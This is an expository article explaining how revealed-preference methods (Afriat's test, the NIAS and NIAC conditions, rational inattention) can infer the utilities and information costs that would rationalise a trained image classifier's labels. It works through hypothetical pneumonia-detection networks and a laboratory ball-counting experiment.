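# Inferring utility functions that rationalise a trained classifier's decisions

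## Treating a classifier as a decision maker

A classifier is a computer program that sorts items into a fixed list of classes. Given a chest X-ray, it might return the label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The two possible errors seldom do equal harm. A missed pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm may only require a radiologist to take a second look. An observer can use the pattern of right and wrong labels from a trained classifier to infer how much each outcome would have to be worth for those labels to be the best ones available. Economists have studied shoppers' choices in a similar way since the 1930s, under the name of revealed preference. Their methods can be applied to neural networks with some changes, and usually yield a range of possible values, sometimes a wide one.

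### From an image to a label

Most image classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. The last step of the chain produces one raw number z for each class. A function called softmax then turns these raw numbers into scores that are positive and add up to one:

score of class j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … )

With two classes, one score is enough because the other is 1 minus that score. *CheXNet* (2017), for example, describes a 121-layer network for detecting pneumonia that outputs one number between 0 and 1. A simple rule turns scores into a label by picking the class with the highest score or, in a two-class problem like this one, by picking "pneumonia" whenever the score passes a threshold set by the user. Scores look like probabilities but may not match actual frequencies. Among X-rays with a score of 0.7, the share that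 really show pneumonia may be far from 70%.

Training adjusts the network's numbers to lower a training loss, which is a penalty for bad scores. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the score on the true class. A score of 0.9 on the true class gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Designers can also multiply the penalty for one class by a class weight. CheXNet's designers did so because pneumonia is rare in the training images, and Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, put the weights at roughly 0.99 for X-rays with pneumonia and 0.01 for those without. Training uses the loss to evaluate scores. An observer using revealed preference infers utilities for labels after training, often without using the loss.

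### Two networks and a thousand X-rays

Suppose a hospital tests two networks on the same 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show pneumonia. Network A flags 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones. Network B flags 95 of the sick and 270 of the healthy. A table of such counts, arranged by true class and assigned label, is called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
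| Network A, pneumonia | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Network A, healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Network B, pneumonia | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Network B, healthy | 270 | 630 | 900 |

These figures are made up, and they are generous. Only about 1.3% of the 112,120 X-rays in the collection that Caplin and his co-authors used carry a pneumonia label, and a computer procedure assigned those labels, not a panel of doctors. "True class" always means the class recorded in the test set, so an error in that record would affect every calculation that follows.

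The prior is the share of each true class in the test set, here 10% pneumonia and 90% healthy. The rows give the share of each class that receives each label. Network A flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, while Network B flags 95% and 30%. The prior and these shares form the decision data, the only information about the network that revealed preference methods use.

Reading down the columns answers a different question, and a more useful one for judging a choice: given that a network has flagged an X-ray, how likely is pneumonia? Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing*, call this the revealed posterior. It follows from Bayes' rule, with x for the true class and a for the label:

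p(x | a) = p(x) p(a | x) / (sum of p(x′) p(a | x′) over all classes x′)

When Network A flags an X-ray, the chance of pneumonia is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 80 in 170, about 47%. When it doesn't, the chance is 20 in 830, about 2.4%. For Network B, the chances are 95 in 365, about 26%, and 5 in 635, about 0.8%. So a flag from Network B is weaker evidence of pneumonia than a flag from Network A, but the lack of a flag from Network B is stronger evidence that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

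The revealed posterior depends a good deal on the prior. If 500 of the 1,000 patients had been sick, Network A with the same error rates would have flagged 400 sick and 50 healthy patients, and the revealed posterior for a flag would have been 89% instead of 47%. Any inference from these numbers is therefore about the network and its test set together.

The revealed posterior is also an average. Some of the 170 X-rays that Network A flagged may have scores close to 1 and others may have barely passed the threshold, but they all get the same label. Caplin and Dean prove that the information a decision maker used is at least as informative as the information we reconstruct from its choices, in the sense that adding noise to the first would produce the second.

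### The inverse question

A utility u(x, a) is a number for the worth of giving label a to an item of true class x. Suppose a correct label is worth 0, a false alarm −1 and a miss −10. For a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia, flagging has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 and not flagging has 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so flagging is better. If a miss is worth only −2, not flagging has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4 and is now better. Changing only the utilities changes which label is better, which is why a label can serve as evidence about them.

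Ordinary decision theory starts from utilities and probabilities and derives the best label. The inverse problem starts from the labels, which can have more than one explanation. A network may miss many pneumonias because its utilities give misses little weight, or because it cannot tell sick lungs from healthy ones. The model therefore has two unknowns, the utilities and an information cost, which is a penalty on the information the labels carry about the true class. Utilities and information costs that together make the observed labels optimal are said to rationalise the decisions, and the feasible set contains all such combinations.

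None of this requires the network to store a utility function. Caplin and colleagues explicitly model a network "as if" it optimised. They accept that people may understand each component of a modern network, but think the whole is too complicated to analyse directly, so they test whether its behaviour matches a simpler model that can be solved. Economists have long treated firms and households the same way.

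### Afriat's shoppers

Suppose an economist records a shopper's purchases and the prices each week. In the first week tea costs $1 and coffee $2, and the shopper spends $5 on one tea and two coffees, although two teas and one coffee would have cost only $4. The shopper must therefore value the first basket more highly. In the second week the prices are reversed, and the shopper spends $5 on two teas and one coffee, although the other basket would have cost $4. No utility function that rises with both goods fits both choices.

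Sydney Afriat made a general test out of this kind of reasoning, in work that goes back to a discussion paper, Afriat (1964), *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*. In the version that Krishnamurthy (2025) gives in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, one looks for two numbers for each week k: φ_k, the utility of the basket bought, and λ_k, a positive number for what an extra dollar was worth that week. For every pair of weeks s and k they must satisfy

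φ_s ≤ φ_k + λ_k × (cost of basket s at week k's prices − cost of basket k at week k's prices)

Some utility function accounts for every purchase exactly when such numbers exist, and the numbers give a formula for one. In the tea and coffee example, the two inequalities would make each basket worth strictly less than the other, so no such numbers exist.

When the test succeeds, there are many solutions, because a finite list of purchases only partly determines the buyer's preferences and any rescaling that keeps the baskets in the same order fits equally well. Krishnamurthy concludes that a single best guess, such as a least-squares estimate, is not useful here, and that one should keep the whole set. Reporting every value the data allow is known as set-valued identification.

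### Adding what the decision maker does not know

Afriat's shopper knows what is in her basket, but a radiologist or a network given a blurred image has only partial information about what it shows. We therefore cannot use a record of choices alone to separate what such a decision maker values from what it can perceive. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) starts its review from this problem. The remedy is to record what was true alongside what was chosen. Such data are hard to collect for people outside the laboratory, but anyone who tests a classifier on labelled images already has them.

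The other ingredient is rational inattention, an idea from the economist Christopher Sims. In *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), a person's actions can depend on what there is to observe only through a channel of limited capacity, measured as engineers measure the capacity of a telephone line. The person cannot take in everything but can choose what to take in. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) describes the choice in two stages. The decision maker first picks an information strategy, which specifies the signals she will receive and how reliable they will be in each state of the world. She then receives a signal, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action. She chooses the strategy to maximise expected utility minus the cost of the information.

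Later models mostly replace Sims's fixed limit with a penalty per unit of information. Information is usually measured as mutual information, the average amount by which the signal reduces uncertainty about the true state. With two equally common classes, a signal that always identifies the class carries one bit, and an unrelated signal carries none. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines the penalty as the payoff a person gives up for each unit acquired. When the penalty is zero, she learns which option is better. When it is positive, she may stop before she is certain, because the penalty for learning more would exceed the expected gain from a better choice. An optimal plan can therefore include mistakes, and they should become rarer where they reduce the payoff more.

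Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a rationally inattentive agent has no reason to acquire information that never changes her action, so each action corresponds to a single signal. In the model, then, the revealed posterior of 47% is the belief behind every flag from Network A. A real network's scores vary among X-rays given the same label, but the model leaves out that variation.

*A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (Caplin and Martin, 2015), first circulated in 2011, gave a condition for choices to be optimal given whatever the decision maker had learned. Caplin and Dean (2015) added a second condition, on whether the learning was worth its cost, and tested both on people in a laboratory. They took utilities as known and looked for the costs of learning. *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy,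 2021) treated both utilities and costs as unknown and applied the two conditions to collections of image-classifying neural networks, in which each network has its own utilities and all share one information cost function.

The meaning of the cost is less clear for a network than for a person. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy describe it as an abstraction of the computing resources used to learn accurate image features. Caplin and colleagues call it a pseudo-cost and warn that it may have no relation to any real expense of running the algorithm. The warning seems right, since the cost is computed from the same confusion matrices as the utilities, without any data on electricity bills or training time.

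### Counting labels or averaging scores

The decision data for Networks A and B came from counting labels. Caplin and colleagues define their data in the same way, as the fraction of test items with each combination of prediction and true outcome. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's main text identifies the network's decision with the predicted label, but their appendix computes p(a | x) as the average softmax score for class a over all test images of true class x, rather than the fraction of those images that the network labelled a.

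The difference can be large. Imagine a third network that gives each of the 100 sick patients a pneumonia score of 0.6 and each of the 900 healthy patients a score of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5 it labels everyone correctly, and the revealed posterior for a flag is 100%. Averaging the scores instead counts the network as flagging 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, or 60 and 180 patients, and the revealed posterior drops to 25%. That figure would be right for a network that drew each label at random with the scores as its probabilities, but classifiers in use do not normally work that way.

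Averaged scores can also change when none of the labels do. Doubling the inputs to softmax makes all the scores more extreme but never changes which class scores highest. In the example, 0.6 becomes about 0.69, 0.2 becomes about 0.06, and the averaged figure for a flag rises from 25% to 57%. Utilities inferred from averaged scores therefore depend partly on how confident the scores are, which is a reason for caution in interpreting them as the value of the labels a user would see.

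Keeping the scores has merit because counting only labels discards all information about how close each decision was. Caplin and his co-authors keep this information without averaging the scores, by treating each score as the network's action. When scores are too finely spread to repeat, they sort them into bins before counting.

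## Recovering utilities from the labels chosen

Network A flagged 170 X-rays, 80 from patients with pneumonia and 90 from healthy patients. Suppose a miss does 10 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. Flagging this group did 90 units of harm, while clearing it would have missed 80 cases and done 800 units, so flagging was the better label. The 830 cleared X-rays include 20 misses, which did 200 units of harm. Flagging them all would have caused 810 false alarms and done 810 units, so clearing was better for this group. But if a miss did 50 units of harm, the 20 misses would add up to 1,000 units, and it would have been better to flag everyone. So a utility that makes a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm cannot rationalise Network A's labels.

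Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, turned this kind of check into a general condition called no improving action switches, or NIAS. A utility u satisfies NIAS if, for every label a in use and every alternative label b,

sum over x of p(x | a) × [u(x, b) − u(x, a)] ≤ 0

The bracket is the gain from changing the label of one item of true class x from a to b. The sum weights these gains by the revealed posterior p(x | a), so it is the average gain from relabelling every item labelled a as b. NIAS requires that no such switch raises expected utility. In the published version of the paper, Caplin and Martin (2015) list recovering utility from choice data among its applications.

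### Why the condition holds when the network's information is hidden

Let y stand for the information from which the network computed a label, such as a full set of scores, which the confusion matrix does not record. If the labels are optimal, then a is at least as good as b for every y that leads to label a:

sum over x of p(x | y) × [u(x, b) − u(x, a)] ≤ 0

The revealed posterior is an average of these hidden posteriors p(x | y):

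p(x | a) = sum over y of p(y | a) × p(x | y)

We multiply each hidden inequality by p(y | a), which is never negative, and sum over y. The left side becomes the NIAS sum, which is at most zero because every term is. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy give this proof for classifiers. It works because the utilities and the proposed switch are the same for every y, so only the probabilities need averaging.

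Because of this averaging, a utility can pass NIAS even though some of the labels were poor choices given the scores. Suppose Network A's 170 flagged X-rays consist of 100 with high scores, 79 of them from sick patients, and 70 with lower scores, only one of them from a sick patient. If a false alarm causes 1 unit of harm and a miss causes 2, flagging the lower-scoring group is a mistake, because it causes 69 units of harm to avoid 2. This utility still passes NIAS for the flagged X-rays, because flagging all 170 causes 90 units of harm, whereas clearing them all would cause 160.

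Caplin and Martin also prove the converse, that any utility satisfying NIAS can rationalise the confusion matrix. A decision maker with such a utility could receive one signal for each label and learn nothing else. Her belief after each signal would be the revealed posterior, so NIAS makes each of her choices optimal, and those choices reproduce the confusion matrix exactly. An analyst who has only one network's confusion matrix therefore cannot rule out any utility that satisfies NIAS, since some information cost will always fit a single network.

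Both directions of the proof assume that the probabilities p(x | y) are the true frequencies of each class, not the scores that the network reports. Caplin and Martin call this assumption rational expectations. For people, they defend it as the result of trial and error in a familiar environment, and they add that without some such constraint a distorted view of the world could rationalise any behaviour. Training on labelled images is a reasonable counterpart to trial and error, but the defence is weaker for a network trained on one hospital's patients and tested on another's. In that case, a mismatch in frequencies between the two hospitals could produce odd utility estimates.

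### The cost ratio with two classes

With two classes, NIAS involves only two differences in utility. The harm of a miss is u(sick, flag) − u(sick, clear), and the harm of a false alarm is u(healthy, clear) − u(healthy, flag). For Network A the two conditions are

80 × harm of a miss ≥ 90 × harm of a false alarm (flagged X-rays)

20 × harm of a miss ≤ 810 × harm of a false alarm (cleared X-rays)

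The ratio r is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. The flagged X-rays give r ≤ 80/90, about 0.89, and the cleared X-rays give r ≥ 20/810, about 0.025. So a miss is between 1.1 and 40.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The two endpoints are the odds of sickness, sick patients divided by healthy ones, in the two groups. This agrees with the usual rule for a single decision. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the rule as acting when the probability of the event is at least c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), where c_FP is the cost of acting wrongly and c_FN the cost of wrongly holding back. In odds, this means flagging a patient when the odds of sickness are at least r. So r is at most the odds among flagged patients and at least the odds among cleared patients.

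The two conditions imply that errors are harmful, so we don't need to assume it. Suppose a false alarm did one unit of good. A miss would then have to do at least 40.5 units of good to be consistent with the cleared X-rays and at most 1.1 to be consistent with the flagged ones, which is impossible.

The interval is wide because NIAS compares Network A with only two alternatives. With two labels, the only switches it considers are changing every flag to a clear, which flags nobody, and changing every clear to a flag, which flags everybody. The comparison still excludes r = 1, where both errors do equal harm, because Network A labels 890 of the 1,000 X-rays correctly and flagging nobody would get 900 right.

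For Network B, r must lie between 5/630, about 0.008, and 95/270, about 0.35. If both networks share one utility function, r must lie in both intervals, so it is between about 0.025 (Network A's lower limit) and 0.35 (Network B's upper limit). A miss is then between 2.8 and 40.5 times as harmful as a false alarm.

We assume that the networks share a utility, and NIAS cannot test that assumption here. The odds of sickness in the whole test set are 100 to 900, or about 0.11. If a network flags a larger share of the sick than of the healthy, the odds must be above 0.11 in its flagged group and below 0.11 in its cleared group, because the two groups together make up the test set. The interval for every such network tested on these X-rays therefore contains 0.11, so any number of them will appear compatible with one utility until we also compare their information costs.

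Greater accuracy also makes the interval wider. For Network A, the upper endpoint is 36 times the lower one. A perfect classifier would flag only sick patients and clear only healthy ones, so any positive r would fit. We can infer r only from errors, since they show how much of one kind of harm came with avoiding the other.

Laboratory experiments allow a check on this arithmetic, because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyse one by Dean and Neligh in which people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. Both cases were equally common and a right answer earned the same in either, so the true ratio between the harms of the two errors was 1. When a right answer earned 5 points, each a one-in-a-hundred chance of a cash prize, the answers divided as follows:

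| | 49 red | 51 red |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "49" | 37% | 20% |
| Answered "51" | 13% | 30% |

An analyst who did not know the payoffs would conclude that the ratio lay between 13/30 (about 0.43) and 37/20 (1.85), an interval that contains the true value. When a right answer earned 95 points, people were right 75% of the time instead of 67%, and the interval widened to about 0.31–2.8.

### Sampling error

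The endpoints are themselves estimates. Network A's lower endpoint depends on only 20 missed patients, and another sample of 1,000 X-rays might well have produced 15 or 25. Caplin and colleagues treat each share in a confusion matrix as a binomial draw, like the share of heads in a series of coin tosses, with as many tosses as there are items of that true class. For a network that flags a share h of 100 sick patients and a share f of 900 healthy ones, the standard error of the logarithm of the upper endpoint is then approximately

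√[ (1 − h) / (100h) + (1 − f) / (900f) ]

For Network A this is 0.11. Replacing h and f with 1 − h and 1 − f gives the standard error for the lower endpoint, 0.20. The resulting 95% ranges are:

| | Lower endpoint of r | 95% range | Upper endpoint of r | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.025 | 0.017 to 0.037 | 0.89 | 0.71 to 1.11 |
| Network B | 0.008 | 0.003 to 0.019 | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.39 |

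A cautious analyst would use the outer limits and report that Network A's r lies between about 0.017 and 1.11. This range includes r = 1, so we can no longer rule out equal harms. The figures for Network B's lower endpoint are rough because they depend on five missed patients.

A larger test set would reduce only this part of the uncertainty. With 10,000 X-rays and the same error rates, the 95% range would shrink to about 0.83 to 0.95 for Network A's upper endpoint and to about 0.022 to 0.028 for its lower endpoint. Even with unlimited X-rays, every value from 0.025 to 0.89 would remain in the feasible set.

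A further problem is that combining networks tends to make the interval look narrower than it should. The shared interval runs from the highest lower endpoint to the lowest upper endpoint, and with many networks these are likely to be endpoints that chance has moved inwards. In the example, the outer limits for the two networks together are about 0.017 and 0.39.

Researchers have mostly used statistics to decide whether people pass or fail NIAS under a known utility. Caplin and colleagues describe a procedure by Dewan and Neligh that uses the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from a person's recorded choices. The person passes if no more than 5% of the samples for each action violate NIAS. Recalculating the endpoints in each new sample would also give a range for r.

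### Ten classes

Suppose a network sorts images into ten equally common classes and labels 90% of each class correctly. Its errors are spread evenly, so it gives each of the nine wrong labels to 1.11% of the images in a class. Suppose only correct labels have utility, and let v_a be the utility of correctly labelling an image of class a.

Among the images labelled "cat", 90% are cats and 1.11% are ships. Relabelling them all as ships would give up 0.9 × v_cat and gain 0.0111 × v_ship. NIAS therefore requires

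v_ship ≤ (0.9 / 0.0111) × v_cat = 81 × v_cat

The same limit applies to every pair of classes. For example, the network's labels are consistent with ships being worth anywhere from 1/81 to 81 times as much as cats.

The limit depends on accuracy in the same way as the interval for r. If errors are evenly spread and accuracy is q, the limit is 9q / (1 − q). A network that is right half the time has a limit of 9, and one that is right 99% of the time has a limit of 891. At 10% accuracy, the accuracy of guessing, the limit is 1 and all classes must be worth the same.

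Real networks make uneven errors, which are more informative. If 90% of the images labelled "cat" are cats and 8% are dogs, a dog can be worth at most 11.25 times as much as a cat. The limits also combine. If 90% of the images labelled "dog" are dogs and 8% are horses, a horse can be worth at most 11.25 times as much as a dog, and so at most about 127 times as much as a cat. This combined limit can be tighter than the direct one, which is 360 if only 0.25% of the images labelled "cat" are horses.

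The NIAS inequalities are linear in the utilities, so these chains don't have to be traced by hand. Caplin and Martin point out that standard linear programming methods can determine whether a solution exists, and Krishnamurthy states the test as a linear feasibility problem whose output is a set of utilities. To find the limits for a particular pair of classes, one can fix the utility of a correct "cat" at 1 and solve for the largest and smallest permitted utility of a correct "ship". Linearity also means that the average of any two solutions is a solution, so every value between the limits is permitted.

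### Changes in utility that leave every label optimal

Two kinds of change to a utility function don't affect whether it satisfies NIAS. The first is multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, which scales every sum in the condition but keeps its sign. The second is adding a number that depends only on the true class, and can differ between classes. This number cancels because NIAS uses the difference in utility between two labels for the same item.

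All four of these utilities give a cost ratio of 0.1:

| | Sick, flagged | Sick, cleared | Healthy, flagged | Healthy, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors penalised | 0 | −10 | −1 | 0 |
| Correct labels rewarded | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rewards doubled | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All sick patients 1,000 lower | −1,000 | −1,010 | −1 | 0 |

No confusion matrix can distinguish between them, however large the test set, so we can't conclude from the labels that catching a case of pneumonia is worth 10 or that missing one is worth −10. The ball-counting experiment shows the same limit in real data. The reward for a right answer rose from 5 points to 95, but the NIAS intervals stayed around a ratio of 1 and didn't reflect the higher stakes. People did become more accurate, which could reveal something about the stakes once the model includes a cost of learning.

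Adding a number that depends on the label changes r. Suppose we subtract 0.5 from the utility of every flag because each one takes up a radiologist's time. In the first row of the table, the harm of a false alarm rises from 1 to 1.5 and the harm of a miss falls from 10 to 9.5, so r increases from 0.10 to about 0.16. Both values fit Network A, but they are different hypotheses that other decision data could distinguish.

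These changes reduce the number of quantities to estimate. A two-class utility has four entries, and removing one free number for each class and one for the overall scale leaves a single quantity, r. A ten-class utility has 100 entries, and removing eleven leaves 89. The earlier example reduced these to nine ratios by giving all errors a utility of zero. In a two-class problem, this assumption loses no generality, because each class has only one wrong label and we can always shift its utility to zero. With ten classes, it restricts the utility by making it exactly as bad to mistake a truck for a car as for a frog.

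### The utility that always fits

If the utility is constant or depends only on the true class, all the differences in NIAS are zero and the condition holds for any confusion matrix. Such a utility can't explain why the network assigned the labels it did, because it makes every other label just as good.

Caplin and Martin exclude utility functions that make every outcome equally good by requiring at least one of the inequalities to be strict, so that some switch of action would leave the decision maker worse off. In one example, she chooses between two actions effectively by coin toss, although one of the two states occurs 80% of the time. One action gives the better prize in the common state, and the other gives it in the rare state. Her choices satisfy the inequalities only if the two prizes are equally good, which the strictness requirement rules out.

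Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that a utility of zero everywhere, with an information cost of zero, passes their test. Their algorithm restricts utilities to values greater than 0 and at most 1. This excludes the zero solution but not a utility of 0.5 everywhere, which also passes if every network has the same positive information cost. A program that reports only that a solution exists may have found only a constant utility like this one. The remedy is to fix the scale of the utilities and then require the inequalities to hold by some margin.

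Even then, a two-class network passes NIAS whenever its labels carry any information about the true class. If all of Network A's labels were swapped, it would flag 20 sick patients and 810 healthy ones, and a utility that rewards errors would rationalise those decisions. To reject such a network, an analyst has to require in advance that errors lower utility.

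## Recovering information costs by comparing classifiers

NIAS shows whether a network's labels make good use of the information behind them, but not whether that information was worth its cost. A single network gives no evidence about the latter. Suppose Network A's information costs nothing and any other information costs a million units of utility. Network A's information is then the best choice under every utility that satisfies NIAS. It would still be the best choice if all costs rose by 50, so we could assign Network A any cost. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare the problem to fitting a line through one point.

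A second network helps only if both face the same cost function. Each network's information is then available to the other at the same cost, and we have to explain why neither network has the other's information. If every network had its own cost function, we could repeat the trick above for each one, and no data could contradict the result.

The common cost function also cannot depend on the utilities. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) compares this to assuming that a firm's technology does not change with the price of its product. A common cost is easier to accept for neural networks with the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, and Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy pool only networks that share one.

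### Swapping information between two networks

Suppose for now that we know the harms. For Network A, a miss does 0.80 units of harm and a false alarm does 0.20. For Network B, a miss does 0.95 and a false alarm does 0.05. The cost ratios are 0.25 and about 0.053, so both networks satisfy NIAS.

Network A's 20 misses and 90 false alarms do 20 × 0.80 + 90 × 0.20 = 34 units of harm over the 1,000 X-rays. With Network B's information there would be 5 misses and 270 false alarms, and by Network A's harms these would do 58 units. The same calculation for Network B completes the table:

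| Total harm over 1,000 X-rays | With A's information | With B's information |
|---|---|---|
| By Network A's harms | 34 | 58 |
| By Network B's harms | 23.5 | 18.25 |

The total harm is 34 + 18.25 = 52.25 when each network uses its own information. If the networks swapped information, it would be 58 + 23.5 = 81.5. No reassignment of the information reduces the total harm, as the no improving attention cycles (NIAC) condition requires.

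If the harms are exchanged, so that a miss does 0.95 units for Network A and 0.80 for Network B, both networks still satisfy NIAS, because 0.053 lies in Network A's interval for r and 0.25 lies in Network B's. But the total is now 81.5, and swapping the networks' information would reduce it to 52.25, so NIAC fails. No common cost function can rationalise both networks, because the swap would reduce the total without changing the combined cost of the information.

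With the original harms, the table also limits the costs. Write c_A and c_B for the costs of the two networks' information. For Network A, its own information must be at least as good as Network B's after costs:

−34 − c_A ≥ −58 − c_B, so c_B − c_A ≥ −24

For Network B,

−18.25 − c_B ≥ −23.5 − c_A, so c_B − c_A ≤ 5.25

Network B's information cost per X-ray minus Network A's is between −0.024 and about +0.005. This range includes zero, so we don't know which network has the higher information cost, even though we assumed we knew every harm exactly. With 1,000 X-rays, the lower and upper endpoints also have sampling errors of about 0.005 and 0.004 per X-ray, if the two networks' mistakes are independent.

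Assuming that better information costs more doesn't determine which network has the higher information cost. Neither confusion matrix can be produced by adding noise to the other, so neither network is more informative in that sense. If cost were assumed to be proportional to mutual information, Network A would have the higher cost, because its labels carry about 0.163 bits about the true class, compared with 0.125 for Network B's. But that conclusion would come from the assumed form of the cost.

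In the ball-counting experiment, which used real payoffs, people's accuracy rose from 67% to 75% when the reward for a right answer rose from 5 points to 95. The extra accuracy was worth 0.4 points per question at the low stakes and 7.6 at the high stakes, so if people chose optimally, it cost them between 0.4 and 7.6 points per question. An analyst who did not know the stakes could use NIAC to infer that they were at least as high when people were more accurate, but not how much higher they were.

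### Relabelling swapped information

A network given another network's information could choose its own labels. Suppose Network A's harms were 0.60 for a miss and 0.40 for a false alarm. Its decisions based on its own information would then cause 48 units of harm. Network B flags 95 sick and 270 healthy patients. Under Network A's harms, keeping those flags would cause 108 units of harm (270 × 0.40), while clearing them all would cause 57 (95 × 0.60). The 5 sick patients Network B already misses add 3 units either way, so the totals are 111 and 60. A fair comparison sets 48 against 60, because 60 is the least harm Network A could cause using Network B's information.

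In general, let p_j(x, a) be the share of test items that have true class x and receive label a from network j. The value of network j's information to network k is

V(k, j) = sum over a of [ the largest value, over labels b, of the sum over x of p_j(x, a) × u_k(x, b) ]

In the bracket, b is the best new label for everything that network j labelled a. When k and j are the same network, NIAS guarantees that the best new label is the old one. In the table above, relabelling made no difference because both cost ratios lie in the interval from 0.025 to 0.35, where neither network's labels can be improved by relabelling.

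This value comes from the confusion matrix, so it leaves out any other information in the scores. Caplin and Dean show that NIAC is still a valid condition. A network's actual information is exactly as valuable to that network as the information we reconstruct from its labels, and at least as valuable to any other network. So if swapping the actual information could not have raised total utility, swapping the reconstructed information cannot either.

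The limits on costs can still be much wider without the scores than with them. Suppose Network B flags 135 X-rays with high scores, 75 of them from sick patients, and 230 with lower scores, 20 of them from sick patients. Under Network A's original harms, the best use of this information is to flag only the high-scoring group, which would do 32 units of harm, compared with 34 from Network A's own information. Network B's information must then cost at least 2 units more than Network A's, whereas the confusion matrices allowed it to cost 24 units less.

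### From cycles to prices

With more than two networks, information can pass around a longer cycle: network 1 takes network 2's, network 2 takes network 3's, and so on until the last takes network 1's. Caplin and Dean state NIAC for every such cycle:

V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) + … + V(m, m) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 3) + … + V(m, 1)

In their work the members of a cycle are different decision problems faced by one person, and here they are different networks. Checking every cycle would take a long time when there are many networks. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead look for one number c_k per network, the cost of its information, such that for every pair of networks k and j

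V(k, k) − c_k ≥ V(k, j) − c_j

Each number has to work in all the comparisons that involve its network, which is how this form takes account of the longer cycles.

To get the cycle condition from the pairwise form, we write the inequality for each network and the next one in the cycle, then add these inequalities. Each cost appears once on the left and once on the right, so the costs cancel.

The other direction needs a proof that suitable costs exist. Caplin and Dean treat this as an assignment problem, where each network is given one piece of information so as to maximise total utility. Any reassignment splits into separate cycles, so NIAC implies that the observed assignment already maximises total utility. A 1957 theorem by Koopmans and Beckmann then gives each piece of information a price, c_k, such that no network would do better with another's information at these prices.

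We can also compute suitable costs directly. We set Network A's cost to zero and consider every chain of networks from Network A to network j. For each step in a chain, we record how much utility the earlier network would gain by using the later one's information. The cost of network j is the largest total over all these chains. NIAC ensures that going around a cycle never increases a chain's total, so a largest total exists. In the two-network example, this gives Network B a cost of −24, the lower limit found above. Adding the same large enough constant to every cost makes them all positive without affecting any comparison.

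### A third network can settle the sign

Caplin and Dean also use chains to tighten the limits on cost differences. Suppose a Network C flags 90 of the sick patients and 198 of the healthy ones, and that by its harms a miss does 0.90 units and a false alarm 0.10. Its own information does 28.8 units of harm, but Network A's would do only 27. If Network C's choice is optimal, Network A's information must cost at least 1.8 units more than its own. For Network B, Network C's information would do 19.4 units of harm instead of 18.25, so Network B's information can cost at most 1.15 more than Network C's. Combining the two,

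c_B − c_A ≤ 1.15 − 1.8 = −0.65

Network B therefore has a lower information cost than network A, although comparing them directly could not show this. The chain in the other direction raises the lower limit from −24 to −16.3.

This conclusion is fragile. If Network B had missed four patients instead of five, the upper limit would have been +0.30 and the sign would again be unknown. Comparing more networks narrows the calculated limits, but an analyst still needs a large test set before relying on a difference this small.

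The limits so far apply only to the difference between the two costs. To limit each cost separately, Caplin and colleagues assume that guessing costs nothing. Under Network A's harms, the best guess is to clear everyone, which does 80 units of harm. Network A's information reduces this by 46 units, so c_A is at most 46. Under Network B's harms, the best guess is to flag everyone, which does 45 units of harm. Network B's information reduces this by 26.75 units, so c_B is at most 26.75. If information also never has a negative cost, both costs are at least zero.

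### A cost for every possible confusion matrix

The numbers c_k apply only to the networks we observed. An optimal choice has to be better than every alternative, including confusion matrices that no network in the collection produced. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy extend the costs to all of them. For any confusion matrix α with the same prior,

C(α) = the largest value, over networks k, of c_k + V(k, α) − V(k, k)

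Here V(k, α) is the value of α's information to network k, with relabelling allowed. The formula charges α at least the cost of network k's own information plus whatever network k would gain from switching to α. Because C(α) is the largest of these amounts, no network gains from the switch once it has paid the cost:

V(k, k) − c_k ≥ V(k, α) − C(α)

The pairwise inequalities ensure that the formula also returns c_k for network k's own confusion matrix. If they failed, some other network's term would be larger, and the formula would give network k a cost above c_k. So if the observed networks satisfy these inequalities, there is a cost function under which each is optimal against every alternative. We don't need data on the alternatives because we can choose their costs.

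In the two-network example, the limits allow equal costs, c_A = c_B = 20. A perfect classifier does no harm, so it would reduce harm by 34 units when measured with Network A's harms and by 18.25 when measured with Network B's. The formula gives the perfect classifier a cost of 20 + 34 = 54.

That figure is a minimum, because any cost function that rationalises the two networks with these utilities and costs must assign perfect information a cost of at least 54. Otherwise, perfect information would give Network A a higher net payoff than its observed choice. Caplin and colleagues call such an alternative "revealed more costly" than the observed choice. The relation can rank two confusion matrices even when neither is a noisier version of the other, because it depends only on how much utility each one gives. If we know a single network's utility, we can derive such lower limits from that network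 alone, but they assume that its choice was optimal and so can't test that assumption.

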